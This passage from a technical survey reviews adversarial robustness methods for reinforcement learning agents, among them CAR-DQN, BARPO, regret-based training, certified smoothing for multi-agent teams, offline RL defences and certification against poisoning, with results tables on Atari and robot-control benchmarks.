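Ordinary training produces fragile agents even if the ordinary optimal policy is already robust. According to the paper, this happens because training makes the average error small but still allows large errors in a few places.

Suppose a state is a number between 0 and 1, and action a1 is worth 1 more than a2 in every state. A network has learned the correct Q-values except in ten evenly spaced intervals, each 0.0001 wide, where it overestimates a2 by 2. Its average error for a2 is 0.002, and without an attack it chooses the wrong action in 0.1% of states. But an attacker with ε = 0.05 can shift the observation from any state into one of these intervals and make the network choose a2. If every Q-value were wrong by less than 0.5, the network would always choose a1.

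Training cannot measure these errors directly because the true Q-values are unknown, so DQN instead reduces the Bellman error, the gap between each Q-value and its training target. If the largest Bellman error (the "Bellman infinity-error") is small, all Q-values are guaranteed to be nearly right. This guarantee is loose. At γ = 0.99, a largest Bellman error of 0.01 still allows a Q-value to be wrong by 1. The paper also constructs an MDP in which a small average error leaves almost every state open to attack. This proves that low average error does not guarantee robustness, but not that this is why fragile agents are fragile.

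### CAR-DQN and CAR-PPO

A program cannot search all states for the largest error, so CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN) approximates it within each batch of recorded transitions. For transition i, it computes

eᵢ = max over ŝ in B(sᵢ) of |rᵢ + γ max Q(sᵢ′, a′) − Q(ŝ, aᵢ)|

using either a gradient search or interval bound propagation (IBP). The loss is a weighted sum of these errors, with weights proportional to exp(eᵢ/λ). With λ = 1, errors of 1 and 2 get weights of 0.27 and 0.73. As λ approaches 0, only the largest error counts, while a very large λ gives a plain average.

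The target is calculated for the true state, because the program has no record of what would have happened at ŝ. Correct differences in value between neighbouring states therefore count as errors. In the toy network at x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, Q(a1) ranges from 1.2 to 1.8. Even if all these values are right, the largest error is 0.3 when the target is 1.5.

The next table compares CAR-DQN with earlier methods. It gives each method's clean return and the lower of its returns under two gradient attacks at 1/255, the perturbation budget used in training.

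| | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 33.9 / 0.0 | 1,317 / 0 | 41,492 / 0 |
| SA-DQN, relaxation | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 46,372 / 44,960 |
| RADIAL | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.1 / 33.3 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 46,224 / 45,990 |
| CAR-DQN, gradient search | 21.0 / 21.0 | 34.0 / 33.7 | 1,307 / 1,243 | 49,700 / 43,286 |
| CAR-DQN, IBP | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.2 / 33.2 | 1,350 / 1,347 | 49,398 / 47,526 |

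At this budget, CAR-DQN gained robustness with almost no loss of clean return. The robust agents started from a trained DQN and had another 4.5 million steps of training, which may explain part of their higher clean return on RoadRunner.

The emphasis on the largest error seems to matter less than the theory suggests. When the program weighted all errors equally but still searched for the worst observation at each state, the agent scored 36,760 under attack on RoadRunner, compared with 48,230 at λ = 1. Using only the largest error in each batch gave 24,540, and the ordinary agent scored 0. Most of the robustness came from searching over perturbed observations, which SA-DQN and RADIAL also do in some form.

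CAR-PPO applies the same weighting to PPO. For each recorded action, it searches for the observation that makes a good action least likely or a bad one most likely, then adds the weighted result to the ordinary PPO loss. Its returns are high both clean and under attack (see the later table), but they vary erratically with λ. On Walker2d, the lowest return under attack was 1,098 at λ = 10, 4,303 at λ = 100 and 1,362 at λ = 1,000, and the paper's main comparison uses the λ = 100 result.

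### The cost of loose bounds

The two versions of CAR-DQN share a loss function and differ mainly in how they find the worst observation, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much loose bounds reduce clean return. IBP lowered the clean return on Freeway from 34.0 to 33.2 and hardly changed it on RoadRunner. On BankHeist, the IBP version had the higher clean return. Relaxation had lowered SA-DQN's clean return on Freeway by more than IBP lowered CAR-DQN's.

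CAR-DQN agents trained without bounds had a certification rate of 0 on all four games. Training with bounds lowers clean return more as the perturbation budget grows, as its failure on Pong at 20/255 showed. In Lipschitz networks, the loss of clean return depends on the type of layer.

### Where training gets stuck

In December 2025, Li and colleagues, largely the group behind CAR-DQN, asked why robust training can still reduce robots' reward so much. They compared ordinary PPO with training against the strongest attacker, which they call adversarially robust policy optimization (ARPO). ARPO lowered the clean return by 32% on Hopper, 55% on Walker2d (56% in the paper), 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. On every robot, it also raised the lowest return under six attacks, which on Ant went from −3,107 to 1,648.

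ARPO uses a gradient search instead of bounds, so loose bounds cannot explain its loss of clean return. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the small steps in which policy gradient methods improve a policy. Training stops when no small step raises the objective, even if a much better policy exists further away. They argue that a strong attacker creates more of these stopping points by lowering the value of the policies between the current policy and a better one.

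They illustrate this with an example that has two states and two actions. In state 1, action 1 gives a reward of −0.45 and leads to state 2 with probability 0.3, while action 2 gives −0.1 and leads there with probability 0.01. In state 2, both actions give a reward of 0.5, but the agent stays there with probability 0.8 after action 1 and 0.01 after action 2. The discount factor is 0.9, and the attacker can show the agent either state at any time.

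Always taking action 1 is best, with an average return of 1.03 over the two starting states. An attack cannot affect this policy, because it ignores the observation. The same is true of always taking action 2, but that earns only −0.65.

Suppose training starts from the policy that always takes action 2. Without an attacker, the agent can improve by taking action 1 more often when it sees state 2, and later learn to do the same in state 1. An attacker prevents this by swapping the two observations. The agent is then penalized for taking action 1 in state 1, and it leaves state 2 immediately. If it always takes action 1 when it sees state 2, its average return under this attack is −2.09, the lowest possible.

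The agent could instead take action 1 more often whatever it sees. The attacker then has no influence, but the return falls to about −0.94 before rising to 1.03. Every small change therefore lowers the return, and training stops at −0.65. In an experiment with this example, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor stopping point.

This example satisfies the ISA-MDP assumption because action 1 is best in both states. The loss of clean return therefore comes entirely from the optimisation, not from the task.

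### A weaker attacker

Li and colleagues propose BARPO, a bilevel version of ARPO, as a remedy. Its attacker searches for the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most, as measured by KL divergence, rather than the one that does the most harm. The agent then trains to take good actions at that observation. SA-PPO searches for the same observation but penalises the change in action probabilities.

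The largest change is not always the most harmful, so this attacker lowers the value of intermediate policies less, and training can pass through more of them. The full method also adds the ordinary PPO loss. A theorem links KL divergence to harm, but only for small changes and for attackers that follow the gradient of the agent's value.

The table gives the clean return and the lowest return under six attacks. It includes CAR-PPO because both papers report tests with the same attacks and budgets.

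| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| ARPO | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| BARPO without ordinary loss | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |
| CAR-PPO, gradient search | 3,711 / 1,652 | 4,755 / 4,303 | 5,053 / 4,860 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

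The second and third rows are the most informative because neither method uses the ordinary loss and only the attacker differs. Training against the weaker attacker gave higher clean returns on every robot and also higher returns under attack. ARPO, which used the stronger attacker, evidently missed better policies rather than trading clean return for robustness.

On Humanoid, ARPO's clean return was only 551, compared with 5,227 for ordinary PPO. Adding the ordinary loss to ARPO raised its clean return to 6,035, and its lowest return under four attacks was still 5,637. So robust policies with a high clean return existed, but ARPO alone had not found them.

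The attacker's strength is a less certain cause. In the code for robots, ARPO's attacker does not plan ahead. It picks an observation for each recorded action after the agent has drawn that action, while a real attacker has to choose the observation first. So the objective may also be too pessimistic.

The results for CAR-PPO raise another doubt, because it uses the same kind of attacker as ARPO and had higher returns under attack than BARPO on all four robots. On HalfCheetah it used λ = 1,000, which probably makes the weights almost equal. Its loss would then closely resemble ARPO's with the ordinary loss added, but that combination's return fell to about 1,090 under attack, compared with 4,860 for CAR-PPO. As printed, CAR-PPO's formula also divides the attack term by the batch size, so the two methods may differ mainly in how much weight they give the attacker.

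### Objectives that are too pessimistic

Maximising the lowest possible return does not reward a policy for doing well when nobody attacks. In *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023) propose minimising regret instead, which they define as the difference between a policy's return without an attack and its return under one. The agent should then avoid situations where a wrong observation would greatly reduce its return, such as driving close to another car.

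They also object to methods that only try to keep the action unchanged. In one driving test, only 5% of attack attempts changed a RADIAL agent's action, but its score fell from more than 22 to 4.16. One of their own agents still scored 20.1 when 60% of attempts changed its action.

Regret alone is a poor objective, because an agent that earns nothing with or without an attack has no regret. In the junction example, the coin flip has a regret of 0. For DQN, Belaire and colleagues therefore train a final network to maximise

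clean value − β × regret

With exact regret, this equals (1 − β) times the clean value plus β times the value under attack, so a higher β makes the agent more cautious. In the CARRL example, action 1 has a value of 8 and a lower bound of 2, while action 2 has a value of 6 and a lower bound of 5. If the lower bounds are used as the values under attack, the regrets are 6 and 1. The agent takes action 1 when β is below 0.4 and action 2 when it is above. Maximising the lowest value corresponds to β = 1.

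Exact regret is hard to optimise because it depends on every possible attacker, so the method replaces it with a sum over time steps. Each term is the reward at the observed state minus the lowest reward the same action would earn at any state within the perturbation budget. The method computes this sum over an episode without an attack, so it misses the harm done when a wrong action leads the agent to a worse state. The sum also provides little information when rewards are rare. On Pong, the DQN version scored 14 under attack, and the PPO version at least 20.1.

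On the highway task, the DQN version had a clean return of 24.85, almost the same as ordinary DQN's 24.91. Its lowest return under two attacks was 18.8, compared with 4.9 for CARRL. On RoadRunner, CARRL had a clean return of 26,510, compared with 43,380 for ordinary DQN and 42,900 for the regret-based agent. CARRL's loss may come from its pessimistic rule, from its bounds, which are very loose on Atari networks, or from both. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

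The regret-based methods still lost some reward. On HalfCheetah, the PPO version had a clean return of 4,426, 20% less than ordinary PPO's 5,566. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that regret is conservative and can lower clean return, especially where few states are risky. They did not test their robot agents against learned adversaries, so how much robustness those agents gained is uncertain.

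### When robust training raises clean return

The SA penalty raised PPO's clean return on Humanoid in 2020, and raised it again in tests by Li and colleagues, from 5,227 to 6,315. BARPO reached 6,615 on Humanoid and raised the clean return on Hopper by 20%.

When a robust policy has a higher clean return than an ordinarily trained one, ordinary training must have stopped short of the best possible policy. The penalty itself may help learning, as Zhang and colleagues suggested. Tuning may also have contributed, since Li and colleagues tried three penalty weights for SA-PPO and BARPO on Humanoid, while ordinary PPO has no such weight.

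These gains do not prove that robustness requires no loss of clean return. If the best possible Humanoid policy earned 8,000, an agent with 6,615 could still be giving up reward for robustness. The loss inherent in a task is the difference between the best clean return of any policy and the best clean return of any robust policy. Both can be calculated for the junction and three-state problems, but nobody knows either figure for Humanoid.

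### One budget and one penalty weight

The apparent loss in clean return also depends on how strongly the designer weights robustness. Li and colleagues trained BARPO with three weights, and the table gives the clean return and the lowest return under attack for each.

| Weight | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,151 / 959 | 4,672 / 1,615 | 5,133 / 749 | 5,596 / 439 |
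| 0.3 | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,557 / 1,413 |
| 1.0 | 3,636 / 1,083 | 4,401 / 3,254 | 3,843 / 3,436 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

On HalfCheetah, a weight of 0.1 gave a clean return 2% higher than ordinary PPO's, but a weight of 1.0 gave one 24% lower. On Hopper, however, the smallest weight gave the lowest clean return, perhaps because training runs vary so much.

Testing a method at a single weight can also distort its comparison with other methods. On Ant, SA-PPO had a clean return of 5,367 and a lowest attacked return of 2,355. BARPO looks more robust than SA-PPO at a weight of 1.0 and less robust at 0.3. Linear interpolation between those two settings gives BARPO an attacked return of only about 1,900 at SA-PPO's clean return. BARPO's higher attacked return on Ant in the main comparison may therefore only reflect a more cautious setting.

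The better choice also depends on the attack budget. On RoadRunner, CAR-DQN with IBP had a higher return than RADIAL without an attack and under a gradient attack with a budget of 1/255. When the budget was 5/255, its return was 15,592 and RADIAL's was 23,248. A designer who expects errors of five brightness levels rather than one would therefore choose RADIAL and accept a clean return about 6% lower.

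## Teams of agents and learning from fixed data

The certificates described so far are for a single agent that learned by trial and error. Researchers have proved much less about two harder settings. In a team, one agent's mistake may or may not affect the others. In offline learning, an agent learns from recorded data and cannot try actions out. Of the new defences below, only a smoothing method for teams and a voting method against altered training data come with certificates. The others have only been tested against attacks.

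### Attacks on one agent or on all of them

In a cooperative team, each agent acts on its own observation and all agents share one reward. An attacker may alter the observations of one agent, several or all. Changing one agent's action may not reduce the team's reward. For instance, if two robots are heading for the same parcel, sending one the wrong way does no harm.

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an attack that searches for the most important agents at each step. It keeps 400 candidates, each a list of agents and wrong actions for them, and repeatedly recombines these candidates to find the one with the lowest estimated team value. It then alters the chosen agents' observations to induce those actions. Value estimates from the team's own training may be unreliable here because they are based on the assumption that every agent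 acts well, so Zhou and Liu trained a new value network on episodes that included random actions.

The number of agents under attack also determines how many outcomes a certificate has to cover. Suppose ten agents have two actions each, and none has an action certificate at some step. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible joint actions if the attacker can perturb all ten agents, but only 11 if it can perturb just one.

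### Smoothing a team's policy

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended randomized smoothing to teams of agents. Their method adds Gaussian noise to all observations 10,000 times, and each agent takes the action it chose most often, whereas CROP averages Q-values over the noise. Each agent's certified radius comes from CROP's formula, with the averaged Q-values replaced by confidence limits on the shares of the agent's two most frequent actions.

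The program could instead count joint actions and compute one radius for the whole team, but this would give a much weaker guarantee. Suppose ten agents have two actions each, and each takes its usual action in 95% of the noisy samples. All ten do so together in only 60% of samples, and each joint action in which one agent deviates occurs in about 3%. Ignoring sampling error, the joint certificate allows a total change of about 1.05σ across all ten observations, while separate certificates allow a change of 1.64σ to every agent's observation. Mu and colleagues therefore certify each agent separately and use the smallest radius for the team.

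### Certifying many agents at once

If ten agents each have a certificate at 99% confidence, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong is at most 10 × 1% = 10% by the union bound, which leaves 90% confidence in all ten together. If each agent needs a new certificate at each of 200 steps, there are 2,000 certificates, and the bound gives no guarantee because 2,000 × 1% is more than 100%.

The simplest remedy is to raise the confidence level of each certificate. For 99% confidence in ten agents together, each needs 99.9%. Mu and colleagues consider such corrections too conservative, but with 10,000 samples they reduce the radius only slightly, as with CROP. In the example above, sampling error reduces each agent's radius to about 1.60σ at 99% confidence. Requiring 99% confidence in all ten agents together reduces it to 1.58σ, and requiring it in all 2,000 certificates together reduces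 it to 1.56σ.

They instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false certificates among those issued. For each agent, the program computes a p-value, the probability of a count at least this high if the true share of the agent's usual action were only one half. It sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/N, where N is the number of agents and α is 0.01. The first k agents pass. With four agents and p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.3, three agents pass. The stricter rule, which requires every p-value to be at most α/N = 0.0025, would pass only one.

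However, a radius for the whole team requires every certificate to be right, and limiting the expected share of false certificates does not ensure this. If one of ten certificates is false in 10% of cases and none is false in the rest, the expected share is 1%, but confidence that all ten are right is again 90%.

Before applying the procedure, the program multiplies each p-value by the agent's importance, which is how much higher the estimated team value is for the agent's chosen action than for its average action. Agents whose choice hardly matters therefore pass more easily. This weakens the statistics further, because doubling all rewards doubles every corrected p-value without making the agents any more or less robust. The importance also depends on value estimates for unusual actions, which Mu and colleagues consider unreliable. The program leaves agents that fail the test out of the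 minimum, so the team's radius does not cover them.

### A lower bound on the team's reward

For the team's reward, Mu and colleagues use a tree search like CROP's. At each state, an agent that passes its test contributes only its most frequent action, while an agent that fails contributes its two most frequent ones. The search simulates every combination and returns the lowest total reward and the smallest radius it found. Like CROP, it can skip branches only if rewards are never negative.

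As printed, the search can miss a branch. For an agent that fails the test, the radius only ensures that its two listed actions keep a combined share of at least one half. An attack could leave them with 26% each and give a third action 48%, so the agent would take the third action. Requiring a combined share of two thirds would rule this out but make the radius smaller.

The table shows the results for σ = 0.1. Of the two training algorithms, VDN adds up the agents' values, while QMIX combines them with a network.

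| | Certified radius | Certified return | Return under gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, two agents, VDN | 0.031 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| Checkers, two agents, QMIX | 0.038 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| Switch, four agents, VDN | 0.036 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Switch, four agents, QMIX | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

If the certified returns are correct, they are exact wherever the last two columns agree. On Checkers, the QMIX team has a slightly larger radius but a guaranteed return only a quarter as high. The guaranteed return of −20 on Switch is of little use. With VDN, one of the two Checkers agents was much more robust than the other. Mu and colleagues suggest that VDN lets one agent end up with a simple strategy once its partner has learned a useful one.

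They also tested the method on single SA-DQN agents playing Freeway, where it gave tighter bounds than CROP. One reason is that the method ignores actions that never occur in the noisy samples.

### When no equilibrium exists

Each agent in a team needs a policy that suits the others' policies. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Han and colleagues give every agent its own attacker, count the attackers as players, and require the equilibrium to hold from every starting state. They show that such an equilibrium may not exist.

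Han and colleagues give an example with two agents, two states and a discount factor of 0.99. The agents earn a reward of 1 if they take the same action in state 1 or different actions in state 2, and they then stay in the same state. Otherwise they earn nothing and move to the other state. The attackers can make either agent observe either state. The researchers argue that an equilibrium for state 1 requires the agents always to take the same action, while one for state 2 requires them always to take different actions, so no policy satisfies both.

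But they overlook the case where both agents choose their actions by coin flip. If only one agent changes its policy, the two still match half the time, so neither can gain by changing alone. The attackers have no influence either. This is therefore an equilibrium from both states, but its return is only 50, while a team that always matches earns 100 from state 1 and 99 from state 2.

The theorem is still true, because the three-state problem proves it. With one agent and one attacker, an equilibrium from every state would give a policy that is best in every state, but the three-state problem has no such policy. Adding a second agent whose actions have no effect makes it a team problem.

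He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, report that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions, the agents share one reward, and, in each state, the attacker's options correspond one to one to the states it can show. These conditions cannot be sufficient, since the three-state problem meets all of them. Han and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, describe the last condition as a restriction on the attackers' policies, which must be one-to-one relabellings of the states. If the relabelling is also fixed, the attacker can never make two states look alike, and the result is an ordinary game with renamed states, which has an equilibrium.

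Han and colleagues instead maximise the average worst-case return over known starting states. Their algorithm, RMA3C, approximates this by training the agents and their attackers together. In a task where three agents must cover three landmarks, the team scored −401 under attack, compared with −516 for the best of three standard methods. RMA3C's agents had trained against these same attackers, so new ones might do more damage.

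Other work on teams adapts ideas from single-agent research. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, aim for robustness by controlling the policy's Lipschitz constant. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing for agents that must find paths around one another.

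### Attacks on observations and actions together

An observation certificate limits what the policy outputs, but an attacker may also alter the actions before they reach the motors. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) attacks both observations and actions. It first changes each number in the chosen agents' observations by up to 0.02, then each component of the resulting actions by up to 0.05. Both steps use gradients to lower the estimated team value and push the actions away from the original ones.

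The table gives the average reward when three agents chase one prey and the attacker perturbs all three. FACMAC and MADDPG are standard training algorithms for teams.

| | No attack | Observations only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACMAC | 194.7 | 189.2 | 179.3 | 175.4 |
| MADDPG | 134.6 | 131.8 | 129.7 | 127.3 |
| MADDPG with ATLA | 122.3 | 119.8 | 115.0 | 113.8 |
| MADDPG with PA-AD | 140.4 | 135.7 | 133.1 | 130.7 |

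The last two teams had trained against learned attackers on their observations, but they lost a slightly larger share of their reward than the undefended MADDPG team. In these four cases, the combined loss was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate losses, although Guo and colleagues argue that the two attacks reinforce each other. For FACMAC, the combined loss was 19.3, compared with 5.5 + 15.3 = 20.8. The differences are also uncertain. Rewards varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 70 to 95, so even an average over 2,500 episodes has a standard error of 1.4 to 1.9.

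None of these teams had a certificate, and a certificate would cover only the first step of the attack. Suppose it proves that observation errors shift a force by at most 0.03. An attacker who can add another 0.05 to the action can then shift the force by up to 0.08. With a finite set of actions, the policy may provably choose the right action, but the attacker can still replace it with another.

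### Perturbed observations outside the data

Offline reinforcement learning suits tasks where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, such as medical treatment. Its main difficulty is that the data don't show the results of most actions. Suppose three actions are all worth 5, but the data include only the first. A network might estimate the others at 3 and 9. Training uses the highest estimated value in the next state, so it picks the 9 and passes the error on to earlier states. An agent that could try the action would soon discover the mistake. Offline methods therefore lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions.

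Perturbed observations add to this problem. An observation within ε of a recorded state may lie where there are no data, so both the Q-values and the policy's action there are guesses. Smoothing the Q-function towards the recorded state can make these guesses worse. For example, if the recorded state is just short of a cliff edge, smoothing raises the values of states beyond the edge.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, combine smoothing with caution. They train ten Q-networks and add three penalties:

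- The Q-values of a recorded action should change little near the recorded state. Increases cost more than decreases. With one possible setting, an increase of 1 costs 0.8 and a decrease of 1 costs 0.2.
- For perturbed states and the actions that the policy would take there, training lowers each network's value by the standard deviation between the networks. If three networks gave 8, 10 and 12, the targets would be about 6.4, 8.4 and 10.4.
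- The policy's action probabilities should change little near recorded states, as with the SA penalty.

Without an attack, RORL averaged 85.7 across 15 datasets for simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. EDAC, the best earlier method in the comparison, averaged 82.9 and needed up to 50 Q-networks. Yang and colleagues trained separate agents with larger perturbations for the attack tests, so the clean scores are not those of the attacked agents. On three datasets, RORL's return fell less under attack than EDAC's. Removing the uncertainty penalty did the most harm, and removing the smoothing of the Q-values did the least.

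These are test results only, since RORL searches for harmful observations by sampling. The attacks were gradient searches and random samples rather than learned adversaries. One attack looked for the action with the lowest Q-value according to the agent's own networks, which may be wrong there. Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one when there is no attack, but it holds only for environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

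A policy trained offline is an ordinary network, so bound propagation and randomized smoothing can certify its actions as before. The Lipschitz-limited imitation policy mentioned earlier also learned from recorded behaviour, and its loss of performance is bounded. But an action certificate proves only that the action stays the same, and we have less reason to believe that an action learned offline is good. CARRL's certificate would rely on the doubtful Q-values. Return certificates from CROP or Policy Smoothing require a simulator or thousands of new episodes, which may be unavailable in the tasks that call for offline learning.

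### Poisoned training data

All these certificates assume that the attacker acts after training. An attacker can also alter what the agent learns from, which is called poisoning, and perturbed observations can be used in either kind of attack. Xu and colleagues describe an attack that changes a DQN agent's observations while it is still learning. The attacker trains a copy of the agent's network alongside the original, computes the perturbations on the copy, and uses them to corrupt the original.

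COPA, which Fan Wu and others proposed in 2022, certifies offline policies against poisoning. It divides the recorded episodes into separate subsets, trains one policy on each, and lets the policies vote on every action. One altered episode can affect only one subset and therefore only one vote. If 30 of 50 policies vote for one action and 20 for another, altering four episodes can at worst change the vote to 26 to 24, so the first action is certified against four altered episodes.

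Neither kind of certificate replaces the other. COPA's vote assumes that the agent sees the true state. A certificate against observation errors takes the trained weights as given, so it doesn't protect against poisoned training data. If such data have taught a robot to drive through red lights, the certificate may prove that the robot will still do so when its camera image contains small errors.
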